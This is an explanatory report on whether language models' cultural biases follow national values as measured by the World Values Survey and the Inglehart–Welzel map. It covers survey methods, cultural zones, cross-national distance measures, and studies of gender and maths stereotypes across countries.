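# Do language models' social biases follow the cultural values of nations?

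## How nations' values are measured and mapped

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge collections of human writing. Their answers contain stereotypes, preferences for some groups over others, and opinions about how people should live. In surveys, people's values differ from country to country in fairly regular ways. The question is whether the models' stereotypes, group preferences and stated values differ across countries in the same way, and whether people's own social biases do.

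Many comparisons of language models with nations use the Inglehart–Welzel map of national values, named after the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. The map shows each country as one point, calculated from answers to ten survey questions.

### The surveys

The World Values Survey (WVS) is a network of national research teams that has interviewed people about religion, family, politics and work since 1981. Interviewers meet respondents face to face and ask them about 250 questions, according to *World Values Survey*, a page on the project by Sweden's Institute for Futures Studies. The samples are meant to represent whole populations, and the survey catalogue of IHSN, a network for household surveys, lists the target as all residents aged 18 to 85, citizens or not. Each national team raises its own money. Inglehart and Welzel (2005) say in *Exploring the Unknown* that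 the early rounds over-represented rich countries because colleagues and funds were harder to find in poor ones.

The World Values Survey has run seven rounds of fieldwork, called waves, from the first in 1981–1984 to the seventh in 2017–2022, and an eighth has begun. A sister project, the European Values Study (EVS), asks the same key questions in Europe. Researchers merge the two datasets into one, the Integrated Values Surveys.

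Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, used the merged WVS and EVS data to compare five OpenAI models (GPT-3, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o) with nations. For 2005 to 2022, they counted 95 countries and territories in the WVS and 47 in the EVS, with 30 in both, for a total of 112 and 393,536 sets of answers. They then dropped Egypt, Kuwait, Qatar, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, where at least one of the ten questions had no valid answers, leaving 107. All five are mainly Muslim countries, so dropping them reduces coverage of one part of the map more than the rest.

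The official map instead uses older survey waves for some countries without a recent survey, according to Leuphana University's *New World Values Survey* (2023), a press release for the 2023 edition. That edition covers 111 societies, including Egypt and Qatar. Two studies that use "the map" can therefore differ in which countries they cover and how old the answers are.

### Ten questions and two dimensions

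A value dimension is a scale on which survey answers give each nation a score. The map has two dimensions, and the vertical one runs from traditional to secular-rational values. Inglehart and Welzel describe people in traditional societies as stressing religion, ties between parents and children, deference to authority and national pride, and as rejecting divorce, abortion, euthanasia and suicide. People in secular-rational societies tend to hold the opposite views on all of these.

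The horizontal dimension runs from survival to self-expression values. At the survival end, people put economic and physical security first, trust others little and tend to be intolerant of outsiders. At the self-expression end, they care more about well-being, quality of life and having a say. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes this second dimension as the degree to which people plan their lives free of obligations to relatives.

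Dozens of survey questions relate to these two dimensions, but ten are enough to reproduce them, five for each. The University of Denver's *World Value Survey Data* lists the ten questions and how strongly each correlates with its dimension across 65 societies surveyed in 1990 and 1996. The table shows the strength of each correlation but not its direction.

| Dimension | Item | Possible answers | Correlation |
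|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional / secular-rational | Importance of God in one's life | 1 (not at all) to 10 (very) | 0.91 |
| | Autonomy index | Up to five qualities that children should learn at home | 0.88 |
| | Whether abortion is justifiable | 1 (never) to 10 (always) | 0.78 |
| | Pride in one's nationality | 1 (very proud) to 4 (not at all proud) | 0.78 |
| | More respect for authority in future | Good, don't mind, bad | 0.72 |
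| Survival / self-expression | Post-materialist index | The two most important of four national aims | 0.86 |
| | Happiness | 1 (very happy) to 4 (not at all happy) | 0.81 |
| | Whether homosexuality is justifiable | 1 (never) to 10 (always) | 0.78 |
| | Signing a petition | Have done, might do, would never do | 0.77 |
| | Trust in other people | Most can be trusted, or one must be careful | 0.56 |

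Two of the items need some arithmetic. One is the autonomy index, which uses only four of the qualities on the list: religious faith, obedience, independence and determination. A quality scores 1 if the respondent picks it and 2 if not, and the index is faith plus obedience minus independence minus determination. Someone who picks only independence and determination of these four gets (2 + 2) − (1 + 1) = 2, and someone who picks only faith and obedience gets −2.

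The post-materialist index is based on which two of four aims respondents choose: keeping order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government and protecting free speech. Respondents who choose the first two score 1, those who choose the last two score 3, and those who choose one from each pair score 2.

### From answers to a point on the map

Tao and colleagues follow the survey association's instructions, which start from individual respondents. Because the ten answers come on different scales, they first standardise each item by subtracting its average over all respondents and dividing by its standard deviation. This keeps a ten-point scale from outweighing a question with two options.

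The second step is principal component analysis. It finds the weighted sum of the ten standardised answers that varies most between respondents, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. Varimax rotation then turns the two axes so that each item weighs heavily on one and lightly on the other, which makes the axes easier to name. Each respondent gets two scores. PC1 is their position on survival versus self-expression values, and PC2 is their position on traditional versus secular-rational values.

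These two numbers keep 39% of the variation in people's ten answers, so most of the differences between individuals are lost. Two dimensions should capture more of the variation between countries, because averaging cancels out individual differences. Inglehart and Welzel report from earlier work that two dimensions account for over half of the variation between countries. That figure comes from a longer list of questions, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable.

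A published formula then turns the scores into map coordinates:

x = 1.81 · PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 · PC2 − 0.01

A respondent with PC1 = 1 and PC2 = 0.5 has an x of 1.81 + 0.38 = 2.19 and a y of 0.805 − 0.01 = 0.795. She is well to the right on self-expression and somewhat above the middle on secular-rational values. A respondent who is average on everything scores zero on both components and is at (0.38, −0.01).

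Finally, Tao and colleagues take the mean over all respondents in a country for each survey year, then the mean over the years. A country surveyed in 2006 and 2018 therefore ends up halfway between its two positions, even if its values changed a lot in between. Averaging also hides disagreement within a country. If half the people in a country had the same scores as the respondent above and the other half had the opposite scores, PC1 = −1 and PC2 = −0.5, the country's point on the map would be (0.38, −0.01), even though nobody there holds that position.

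*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026), a study of twelve language models, computes each country's mean answer to the ten questions, standardises those means and then runs the component analysis on them. It includes only the 88 countries with complete data. The resulting components describe how countries differ, whereas components computed from individuals' answers describe how people differ, including people within one country. Both studies use the same rescaling formula but apply it to scores with different spreads, so one unit of distance on one map need not equal one unit on the other. A model's "distance from Sweden" may therefore not be comparable across papers that use different maps.

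The map is fairly stable however researchers build it. The World Values Survey reports that countries have kept similar relative positions since the early 1980s, and that populations move towards the upper right as they grow richer and better educated. The survey's association calls this movement an "emancipatory moral progression", which adds a judgement to the measurement.

### The eight cultural zones

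A cultural zone is a named group of countries on the map. The World Values Survey's *The Inglehart-Welzel World Cultural Map (2020)* (2020) has eight:

- Protestant Europe (Sweden, Denmark, Germany)
- Catholic Europe (Spain, France, Poland)
- Orthodox Europe (Russia, Greece, Serbia)
- English-speaking (the United States, Great Britain, Australia)
- Confucian (China, Japan, South Korea)
- Latin America (Mexico, Colombia, Argentina)
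- West and South Asia (India, Vietnam)
- African-Islamic (Egypt, Nigeria, Jordan)

The zone names mix several criteria. Some refer to a religious tradition, one to a language, and others to geography. A country counts as Protestant or Catholic because of the church that shaped it historically, even if few people there now attend services. A country's score does not decide its zone. Inglehart and Welzel do not quite say this, but they assigned zones to twelve countries before using any survey data from them, to predict what the first surveys there would find. They put Indonesia in the Islamic zone and Luxembourg in Catholic Europe on heritage alone. They put Vietnam in South Asia, although one could argue for the Confucian zone.

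A country can score closer to a country in another cultural zone than to one in its own. In Inglehart and Welzel's figures for the 1999–2001 surveys, Poland scored −0.56 on self-expression values and −0.44 on secular-rational values. India scored −0.50 and −0.53, a distance of about 0.11 from Poland. Austria, which is in the same zone as Poland, scored 1.48 and 0.22, a distance of about 2.14. Poland was therefore about twenty times closer to India than to Austria.

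The boundaries between zones are also inexact. The Institute for Futures Studies warns that the maps are "manually drawn and therefore approximate", and the list of zones has changed over time. In 2005 Inglehart and Welzel used nine, with sub-Saharan Africa separate from the Islamic countries. Some researchers also doubt that people in one zone resemble each other more than they resemble outsiders.

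Zones help predict countries' values, though they overlap with wealth. Inglehart and Welzel tried to predict the scores of 64 societies from a few facts about each. Income per head alone explained 60% of the differences on survival versus self-expression values but only 14% on traditional versus secular-rational values. Zone alone explained 52% and 59%, respectively. Income, employment structure, years of communist rule and zone together explained 84% and 80%. The zone results need caution because the researchers computed their zone measure from how countries in each zone had answered in earlier waves. The results show that zones predict values, but not whether religion, language or something else is responsible.

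A language model that had learned only which countries are rich could rank nations fairly well on self-expression. It would do badly on the traditional dimension, so that dimension is a harder test of what a model has learned about cultures.

### Hofstede and Schwartz

Other researchers classify national values differently. Ralston, Egri and colleagues (2011) use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme and name three others as perhaps the best known: Inglehart's, the GLOBE project's, and the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede's.

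Hofstede first based his scheme on questionnaires that IBM employees had filled in around 1970. Its later form scores nations on six dimensions: power distance (how readily people accept inequality of rank), individualism, masculinity, uncertainty avoidance, long-term orientation and indulgence. Individualism, the dimension that comes up most often in work on stereotypes, is the degree to which a society puts a person's own goals and ties before those of the group. Its opposite is collectivism. Individualism is close to the World Values Survey's idea of self-expression, which stresses independence from kin. But the two scores come from different questions put to different people, so a result about one may not hold for the other.

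Schwartz's theory starts from what individuals want and has ten basic values, including security, tradition, achievement and benevolence. A later version splits the ten into nineteen. *AI Psychometrics* describes the current questionnaire, in which respondents read 57 short portraits of people and rate how similar each person is to them. One portrait reads "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to her". Schwartz describes whole societies with a shorter set of value orientations, which contrast, for example, embeddedness in the group with autonomy.

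The schemes overlap enough that researchers have tried to combine them. *Elements of Schwartz's Model in the WVS* places ten Schwartz-style questions from the WVS in a common framework with Inglehart's and Hofstede's dimensions.

### Values and social biases

*AI Psychometrics* defines values as beliefs about desirable goals or conduct that hold across situations and guide people's judgments. One example is the belief that obedience is important in a child. A social bias is a systematic difference in how someone describes, judges or treats different groups of people. Social biases include stereotypes, such as "women make poor engineers", and preference for one's own group.

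Across countries, national values and social biases go together to some extent. In the University of Denver's figures, nations nearer the survival end have more people who would not want foreigners, homosexuals or people with AIDS as neighbours (a correlation of 0.80). They also have more people who think men make better political leaders (0.88) or that university matters more for a boy than for a girl (0.81). These high correlations are the best reason to expect that social biases might follow national values.

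One of the ten items is a question about whether homosexuality is justifiable, which comes close to asking for a judgement on a group, so some of the agreement between the map and hostility to gay people is built in. The correlations are also based on national averages, so they do not show that people with survival values are more prejudiced than others in the same country.

The larger difficulty is that these questions cover little of social bias. The share of people who reject foreigners as neighbours doesn't show which foreigners they have in mind or what they believe about them. That probably depends on a country's minorities, neighbouring countries and past wars, and two countries at the same point on the map can differ on all three. The ten items also don't cover beliefs such as which jobs suit women or whether old people are competent. Similarly, a language model asked to answer as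 a Russian could shift towards survival values and still describe women and migrants as before. Testing whether biases follow values therefore requires measuring the biases separately, in both people and models.

### Near a region, in the right order, in the right groups

Studies of language models report three different findings that readers, and sometimes researchers, run together.

When Tao and colleagues put the ten questions to their five OpenAI models without naming a country, the answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European nations. Researchers often call such models WEIRD (Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic), a label for the populations that psychologists have studied most. The label is less precise than any zone on the map and has no coordinates. A single position on the map, such as one near Finland or the Netherlands, doesn't show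 how a model distinguishes Egypt from Japan.

Testing whether a model ranks countries as the surveys do requires a separate answer from the model for each country. A model can easily rank countries well while its scores are far from the surveys', or the reverse. On self-expression, the 1999–2001 scores were 2.22 for Sweden, 1.64 for the United States, 0.93 for Italy, 0.68 for Japan and −0.50 for India. A model that scored all five countries exactly one unit too high would still rank them perfectly. A model that gave every country Italy's 0.93 would have a smaller average error, only 0.74, but would not distinguish Sweden from India.

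Researchers can also group countries by the model's answers and compare the result with a grouping from the surveys. A common measure of agreement is the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when two groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree no more than chance. In this report, "tracking" means that the model's answers and the surveys agree on how countries differ, in their order or in their grouping, and not just that the model's answers are close to one region's values. The same distinctions apply to stereotypes, with a measure of each country's biases in place of its value scores.

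The result of a test of how well a model groups countries depends heavily on which grouping the test treats as correct. If the test uses the eight zones, a model that reproduced every survey score exactly would still lose points, because the survey scores themselves place Poland next to India and far from Austria. A fairer test groups the survey scores and the model's answers by the same method and compares the two results. If a study uses the zones, its result means little without knowing how well real people's answers sort into them.

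## How distinct the cultural zones are among people

Researchers disagree about how neatly people's own answers sort into the eight cultural zones. The best-known case for the zones is Inglehart and Baker's *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values* (2000), which uses three waves of the World Values Survey, covering 65 societies that contain 75% of the world's population.

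### Heritage and wealth

Inglehart and Baker contrast two old ideas about culture. Modernisation theorists, from Karl Marx to Daniel Bell, expected economic development to change cultures everywhere. Others, from Max Weber to Samuel Huntington, thought that cultural traditions last and shape societies independently of economic development.

The surveys supported both. Economic development was associated with a shift away from absolute norms, towards values that Inglehart and Baker describe as rational, tolerant, trusting and participatory. But countries with a Protestant, Catholic, Orthodox, Confucian or communist past still differed in ways that development did not explain. Countries seem to move in a similar direction as they develop, but from different starting points, so a rich Confucian country need not end up with the values of a rich Catholic one. In later figures from Inglehart and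 Welzel, heritage mattered most on the traditional dimension, where cultural zone predicted scores far better than income did.

Communism, one of Inglehart and Baker's five heritages, has no zone of its own on the map. Poland and China have each had decades of communist government, but Poland is in the Catholic Europe zone and China is in the Confucian zone.

### How far apart countries are

Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, measured how much countries differ without using zones or value dimensions at all. They took the answers of 170,247 people in 80 countries to a wide range of World Values Survey questions from 2005 to 2014, and applied a formula that geneticists use to compare populations:

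distance = (T − W) / T

T is the chance that two people drawn at random from the two countries combined give different answers. W is the same chance for two people from the same country. The distance is 0 if the two countries answer identically, and 1 if everyone in one country says yes and everyone in the other says no.

Suppose two countries have equal populations, and one third of people in one and two thirds in the other approve of divorce. Two people from the same country disagree with probability 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 ≈ 0.444. Half of the combined population approves, so two people drawn from it disagree with probability 0.5. The distance between the countries is (0.5 − 0.444) / 0.5, or about 0.11.

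This is close to the average distance Muthukrishna and colleagues found between the United States and Japan across all their questions. Their figures for some of the countries on the map are as follows.

| Country | Zone on the map | Distance from the United States | Distance from China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | English-speaking | 0.046 | 0.172 |
| Germany | Protestant Europe | 0.080 | 0.114 |
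| Sweden | Protestant Europe | 0.115 | 0.186 |
| Spain | Catholic Europe | 0.074 | 0.137 |
| Poland | Catholic Europe | 0.076 | 0.147 |
| Russia | Orthodox Europe | 0.085 | 0.089 |
| South Korea | Confucian | 0.092 | 0.073 |
| Japan | Confucian | 0.115 | 0.118 |
| Mexico | Latin America | 0.077 | 0.138 |
| India | West and South Asia | 0.093 | 0.106 |
| Vietnam | West and South Asia | 0.182 | 0.057 |
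| Nigeria | African-Islamic | 0.130 | 0.222 |
| Egypt | African-Islamic | 0.234 | 0.186 |

The English-speaking countries group together fairly well. Canada (0.026), Australia (0.035), Great Britain and New Zealand (0.053) are close to the United States, although Singapore (0.038) is closer than Britain.

The Confucian zone is less distinct. South Korea, Hong Kong and Taiwan are culturally close to China, but Japan is further from China than Russia and India are. The country most similar to China is Vietnam, which the map puts in another zone. Several of the other countries most similar to China, including Russia, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Belarus, share its history of communist rule, which may explain part of the resemblance.

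These figures give distances from only two countries, so they can't show which countries belong in the same zone. Sweden and Colombia are about the same distance from the United States and about the same distance from China, but they are 0.261 apart, more than any distance in the table. The figures can still be evidence against a zone if they show that two of its supposed members are far apart.

The measured distance between countries does not depend heavily on which survey questions are used. When Muthukrishna and colleagues dropped half of the questions at random, the new distances from the United States still correlated at 0.95 with the originals, and those from China at 0.87. Liew, Hamamura and Uchida (2025), in *Machine Learning Culture*, found similar distances by training computer models to guess people's countries from their survey answers and calculating distances from the results.

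### Differences inside countries

The most common objection to comparing nations is that most disagreement about values is between people in the same country. The distance measure quantifies this, because it is also the share of the total variation that lies between the two countries. That share is 11.5% for the United States and Japan, so the other 88.5% lies within them. Even for China and Qatar, the most distant pair in either list, nearly three quarters of the variation lies within the two countries.

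*A New Way to Look at the Data* also finds that different groups of people largely overlap in their answers. It compares people by gender, age, education, income, country and religious denomination on 22 variables, and the average overlap is 93%. That average covers all six kinds of group, so the overlap between countries alone may be lower.

Regions within a country can also differ a lot. Muthukrishna and colleagues found an average cultural distance of 0.11 between regions of India, 0.09 within the European Union, 0.05 within China and 0.01 within the United States. India's regions are, on average, about as far apart as the United States and Japan. The map shows India as a single point but divides the European Union among several zones.

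National differences are still real. Small differences on many questions add up to a recognisable national pattern, even though you can tell little about where a person lives from any one answer. In the divorce example, someone who guessed a person's country from that one answer would be right two times in three. Guessing from the majority of answers to nine such questions would be right 86% of the time, and with 25 questions the figure would be 96%. These figures assume that a person's answers to different questions are unrelated. They are in fact related, so the gain in real surveys is smaller. Combining answers still improves the guesses, which is why Liew and colleagues could use guesses about people's countries to measure distance.

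The objection is stronger against statements about individuals than against statements about national averages. This matters for language models because a model asked to answer as "a person from India" has to portray a particular individual.

### Religion within and across countries

Half of the zones on the map are named at least partly after a religion, and the Confucian zone is named after a similar tradition. But people's values seem to depend more on their country's heritage than on their own religion. Inglehart and Baker found that members of different religions in the same society differed much less than societies did. A Catholic in a historically Protestant country probably has more in common with her Protestant neighbours than with most Catholics abroad. Inglehart and Baker attribute this to schools and mass media, which pass on a national culture to everyone, whatever their religion.

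White, Muthukrishna and Norenzayan (2021), in *Cultural similarity among coreligionists within and between countries*, tested this with the distance measure on 243,118 people in 88 countries. Nation again predicted values better than religion did, but people who shared a religion and a level of commitment to it were more alike than people who did not, both within and across countries. This held when White and colleagues left out questions about religion, and when they accounted for geography, language and government restrictions on religion. Denominations with a more recent common origin also had more similar values.

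That is decent evidence that religion influences the zones. White and colleagues also found that non-religious people in different countries share values, which complicates the zones. The map can't show the values that a secular Pole and a secular Korean share, because it places each of them at a national average.

The map may also exaggerate how much countries differ on subjects other than religion. *Religion and global cultural diversity*, which applies the distance measure to the same surveys, finds that countries differ 5 to 10 times more in how important people consider religion than in how important they consider family, politics or hard work. Among the qualities that children should learn, religion also divided countries most. Two of the five items behind the traditional dimension, the importance of God and the autonomy index, directly reflect these differences. Zones that are distinct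 on the map could therefore be much less distinct on a question such as whether women make good engineers.

### Whether the questions mean the same everywhere

All of these comparisons assume that the same answer means roughly the same thing in every country. But people in some countries choose the ends of a scale more readily than people in others. Two populations could disapprove equally of abortion, yet their averages would differ by two points if one tended to answer 1 out of 10 and the other 3.

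Muthukrishna and colleagues dealt with this by merging answers on the same side, so that "very important" and "rather important" counted as one. That removes differences in answering style but also real differences in how strongly people feel, so the measured distances are probably too small. Merging also doesn't correct for words such as "authority" or "God" whose meaning changes in translation.

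In 2016 the political scientists José Alemán and Dwayne Woods objected more broadly that most countries' scores on value scales built from the World Values Survey were not comparable. If several questions measure one underlying value, the answers should be related to each other in much the same way in every country, and Alemán and Woods tested the scales for this.

Christian Welzel and colleagues replied that such a test can fail for purely arithmetical reasons. Where almost everyone says that abortion is never justifiable, answers vary too little to correlate with anything else, however well people understand the question. They argued that a better test is whether national averages correlate with other features of countries, such as how democratic they are, in the way theory predicts.

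The first part of the reply is convincing, but it shows only that a failed test doesn't necessarily mean a difference in understanding. The second part relies on correlations between countries, which are weaker evidence than they seem.

### Nations are not independent cases

A correlation across 65 countries provides fewer than 65 independent pieces of evidence, because neighbouring countries copy each other and countries with a common ancestor inherit the same habits. Argentina, Chile and Uruguay, for example, are not fully independent tests of a theory.

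A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Take eight countries, four with a northern heritage and four with a southern one, and score each from 0 to 10 on tea drinking and on respect for authority:

- Northern countries: (1, 1), (1, 3), (3, 1), (3, 3)
- Southern countries: (7, 7), (7, 9), (9, 7), (9, 9)

Within each group, tea drinking and respect for authority are uncorrelated. Across all eight countries, the correlation is 0.90, and a standard significance test gives a probability of about 0.002 that a correlation this strong would arise by chance. The test is wrong because it treats the eight countries as independent cases when there are really only two. The southern countries inherited high levels of both traits from ancestors who happened to have them.

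Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, simulated data for 236 nations in which two traits had no effect on each other. An ordinary analysis should find a false relationship in 5% of cases. It found one in up to 77% of cases when both traits were strongly similar among neighbouring nations, and in 36% when both were strongly similar among nations with related languages.

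The usual remedies did not work well. Comparing countries only with others on the same continent still gave 35% false results in the first situation, because countries within a continent are related to different degrees. Methods that accounted for how close each pair of nations is did better. Of 50 highly cited articles on cultural values, only 8% had even one analysis that tried to correct for the problem.

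Claessens and colleagues then repeated 12 published analyses with better controls, and in six the relationship was no longer distinguishable from zero. Two of those six concerned cultural values and four concerned economic development. They mostly reran the simplest version of each analysis, so the original claims may hold in a fuller one. Still, the correlations of 0.80 or more between survival values and hostility to outsiders deserve less confidence than a sample of 65 societies would normally justify.

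The same study also offers some of the best support for zones. One objection to zones is that researchers drew their boundaries partly by hand. Claessens and colleagues instead used a family tree of the world's languages, which linguists had built for other purposes. Relatedness on this tree accounted for roughly half of the differences between nations on traditional versus secular values and 80% on survival versus self-expression values. Nations with related languages also tend to have similar levels of wealth, so some of this overlaps with the effect of income.

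Cultural ancestry therefore matters, whoever defines the zones. But a family tree branches at every level, so it gives no reason to choose any particular eight groups. It also gives little support to the Confucian zone, since Chinese, Japanese and Korean belong to separate language families.

### What a model would have to match

Suppose a language model scores the eight tea-drinking countries only by whether they are northern or southern, giving every northern country a 2 for tea and every southern country an 8. Its scores correlate at 0.95 with the true ones, even though they don't distinguish between countries in the same group.

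A model could correlate highly with the surveys across a hundred countries even if it had learned only a handful of regional averages. To show that it has learned more, researchers would have to compare it with a simple rule that gives each country its zone's average, and check whether the model also gets the differences within zones right. For self-expression values, they would also need to compare it with a rule based on income.

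A model could also rank countries passably on individualism using only their cultural closeness to the United States. In the data of Muthukrishna and colleagues, Hofstede's individualism scores correlate at −0.51 with cultural distance from the United States and at −0.02 with cultural distance from China. But closeness to the United States would not be enough for the model to distinguish Vietnam's culture from Egypt's.

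People's answers put Vietnam nearer to China than Japan is, though the map groups Japan with China and puts Vietnam in a different zone. A perfect match between a model and the zones would therefore be suspicious, because it would contradict those answers. The model might have picked up the idea of "Confucian culture" from books and articles about Asia without learning how Japanese or Vietnamese people answer.

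Brazil and Turkey have nearly the same score on Hofstede's individualism scale (38 and 37), but Brazilians' beliefs and values vary more than Turks' do. A model that gave the same typical answer whenever it responded as a Brazilian could match the national average and still misrepresent most Brazilians.

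## Whether people's social biases follow national values

Psychologists have used questionnaires, reaction-time tests and economic games to measure some of the stereotypes and group preferences that the values surveys leave out, and have compared the results with countries' value scores. Some biases match those scores much more closely than others.

### The traits that a culture prizes

Gender stereotypes mostly involve two groups of traits. Agentic traits, such as confidence and determination, help people pursue their own goals. Communal traits, such as warmth and helpfulness, benefit others. In Western countries, people tend to see men as agentic and women as communal.

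In *Men as cultural ideals*, Cuddy, Wolf and colleagues (2015) argued that this pattern partly reflects Western individualism. On their theory, people credit the dominant group, which in most societies is men, with the traits their culture values most. People in collectivist societies should therefore see men as more devoted to others than people in individualist societies do.

Cuddy and colleagues found that Americans rated men as less collectivistic than women, while Koreans rated men as more collectivistic. Among Korean Americans, those who answered in English about Americans showed the American pattern, and those who answered in Korean about Koreans did not. Because the language and the people being rated changed together, this experiment can't show which of them mattered.

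For a wider test, the team reanalysed trait ratings from 26 nations that the psychologists John Williams and Deborah Best had published in 1990. The more collectivist a nation was, the more its people saw collectivistic traits as typical of men. But the ratings were decades old, and only national averages survived. The scale also treated masculine and feminine as opposites, so it could not show when people expected a trait of both sexes.

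*Does Culture Moderate Gender Stereotypes?* (Kosakowska-Berezecka, Sawicki and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger test, run in 2019 and early 2020. The researchers asked 27,391 university students in 62 countries to rate, from 1 to 7, how desirable each of 16 traits was in their society, once for a man and once for a woman. They asked about ideals rather than what men and women are actually like because they thought this was a fairer test of a theory about what cultures value.

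The theory held for communal traits but not for agentic ones. After adjusting for national income, age, gender and the ratings for women, the standardised effect of individualism on communal ideals for men was −0.11. This means that in a country one standard deviation more individualist, communal ideals for men are slightly lower, by about 0.14 points on the seven-point scale. For agentic ideals, the effects were −0.03 for men and −0.02 for women, neither distinguishable from zero, possibly because most of the agentic traits concerned competence, which people everywhere may want in men. Cuddy and colleagues had also found no effect for competence.

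The stereotype of agentic men and communal women appeared almost everywhere. On average, students rated their society as wanting 0.83 points more agency from men than from women, and 0.70 points more communion from women than from men. The gap in communion was wider in individualist countries, but it could differ a lot between countries with similar values.

| Country | Zone on the map | Individualism | Communion desired in men | Communion desired in women | Gap |
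|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | English-speaking | 91 | 5.12 | 6.04 | 0.92 |
| Sweden | Protestant Europe | 71 | 5.15 | 6.04 | 0.89 |
| France | Catholic Europe | 71 | 5.77 | 5.76 | −0.01 |
| Poland | Catholic Europe | 60 | 5.21 | 5.99 | 0.78 |
| India | West and South Asia | 48 | 5.14 | 6.05 | 0.91 |
| Japan | Confucian | 46 | 5.86 | 5.89 | 0.03 |
| Russia | Orthodox Europe | 39 | 5.63 | 5.94 | 0.31 |
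| Brazil | Latin America | 38 | 4.56 | 5.91 | 1.35 |
| Nigeria | African-Islamic | 30 | 5.59 | 5.88 | 0.29 |
| Vietnam | West and South Asia | 20 | 5.88 | 5.93 | 0.05 |

France and Sweden have the same individualism score, but only Sweden has a gap. Brazil's gap is much larger than Turkey's 0.79, although their individualism scores differ by only one point. Zones don't predict the gap much better than individualism does, since France differs from Poland in the same zone, and India from Vietnam. There may be an East Asian pattern, because China (−0.02), Japan and Vietnam all have almost no gap, but these countries span two zones.

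The source's country table seems to contain an error. Five consecutive rows, from Canada to Croatia, appear to list the individualism score of the next country down. Canada is listed at 23, although Hofstede gave it 80. If the analysis used these scores, the error probably weakened the result, because Canada has a wide gap (0.97) and a low score makes it look like an exception. A newer set of individualism scores gave a similar pattern.

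Across the other 57 countries, individualism correlates at about 0.37 with the gap in communion, or 0.32 if England, Wales and Northern Ireland count once, as the United Kingdom. This modest correlation leaves nearly nine tenths of the variation between countries unexplained, and it may overstate the link because countries are not independent cases.

The students also reported their society's expectations rather than their own wishes. Women saw these expectations as more traditional than men did, so a country's score depends partly on who answers.

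### Stereotypes and the division of labour

Social role theory offers another explanation, based on the work people do rather than their values. In this theory, which *Gender at Work Across Nations* describes, people see women caring for children and men holding authority, and conclude that women are naturally warm and men naturally assertive. If the theory is right, countries that divide work differently between men and women should have different gender stereotypes, even if they share the same values.

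A University of Bern team led by the psychologist Christa Nater tested this in 2026, using opinion polls of more than 25,000 respondents from 22 nations in 1995 and 40 nations in 2023. *Gender stereotypes reflect what women and men do in their society* reports that most respondents in every nation thought men were more agentic and women more communal. In most nations, people rated the sexes equal in competence, which includes traits such as intelligence and creativity.

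More people saw women as the communal sex in nations where women were more concentrated in care and service work. More people believed the sexes were equally competent in nations where women earned a larger share of university degrees. The university's account gives the direction of these relationships but not their size, so it's hard to say whether jobs predict stereotypes better than values do.

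Where women had more political power, people saw women as more communal but not more agentic, according to Northwestern University's *Gender stereotypes reflect the division of labor between women and men*. The researchers think this is probably because women tend to head agencies for families and children rather than for finance or defence. The result fits the theory, but almost any result would fit if researchers can choose afterwards which aspect of a job matters.

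The jobs men and women hold could also explain part of what looks like an effect of individualism. Block, Olsson and colleagues (2025), in *The gender gap in the care economy*, found that women outnumber men in care careers by a wider margin in highly developed countries. Those countries also tend to be individualist. Kosakowska-Berezecka and colleagues adjusted for national income but not for the division of labour, so their result could reflect either individualism or the division of labour.

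Individualism had a somewhat larger effect on communal ideals for men than for women. This favours Cuddy's theory, since one would expect the difference if men get credit for what the culture prizes, while the theory about jobs doesn't obviously explain it. But the effects were small (−0.11 and 0.08), so this is weak evidence for choosing between the two theories.

### More equality, stronger stereotypes about maths

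Women are often less well represented in maths-heavy subjects in richer countries with more equal rights than in poorer, less equal ones. Researchers call this the gender-equality paradox. Some think that girls and boys have innately different interests, and that prosperity and freedom make those interests easier to follow.

Breda, Jouini and colleagues (2020), in *Gender Stereotypes Can Explain the Gender-Equality Paradox*, proposed that the stereotype "maths is not for girls" is itself stronger in those countries. They used answers from 300,000 fifteen-year-olds in 64 countries who took part in PISA 2012, an international school assessment. They did not ask the students about girls and maths, because some people hide views that they think others will dislike. Instead, they compared how far girls and boys with the same maths ability agreed with two statements:

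- Doing well in maths is completely up to them.
- Their parents think that maths is important for their career.

Breda and colleagues count it as a sign of the stereotype when boys agree more than equally able girls. On the first statement, the difference ranged from boys agreeing more by 0.33 standard deviations in the Netherlands to girls agreeing more by 0.13 in Kazakhstan.

The resulting index correlated at 0.61 with Hofstede's individualism and at 0.62 with emancipative values, a measure built from World Values Survey answers. These are the strongest links between a stereotype and national values in this literature, and they contradict the expectation that liberal societies stereotype less. The index also rose with income per head (0.47) and with an index of gender equality in work, education, health and politics (0.43).

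The belief that men rank above women showed the opposite pattern. In countries where more people thought university matters more for boys than for girls, the maths stereotype was weaker (−0.53). Breda and colleagues draw on the sociological distinction between male primacy, the belief that men rank above women, and gender essentialism, the belief that the sexes are fundamentally different. A Dutch father may think his daughter has the same right to a career as his son, yet still expect her to prefer psychology to physics.

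They suggest several reasons why essentialism might be stronger in rich, individualist countries. Young people there can earn a good living without maths, so their choice of subject becomes a way to express who they are, and gender is already part of that identity. School maths is also more demanding and competitive in these countries. In the United States, the stereotype was stronger among students from high-income homes than low-income ones, which fits this explanation.

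The maths stereotype also accounted statistically for the paradox. More gender-equal countries had a wider gap between boys' and girls' plans to study or work with maths, with a standardised effect of 0.40. Adjusting for the stereotype reduced this to 0.12, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. When Breda and colleagues adjusted for gender equality, the effect of the stereotype fell only from 0.70 to 0.65.

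This doesn't rule out innate interests. Suppose a girl already wants to be a translator and her parents tell her that maths won't matter much for her career. Her answer would raise the index, even though her parents were responding to her plans and not to a stereotype. Breda and colleagues partly addressed this problem by comparing students with the same declared interest in maths, and their conclusions held. But the index is still inferred from students' attitudes, so I trust its link with values more than the causal claim.

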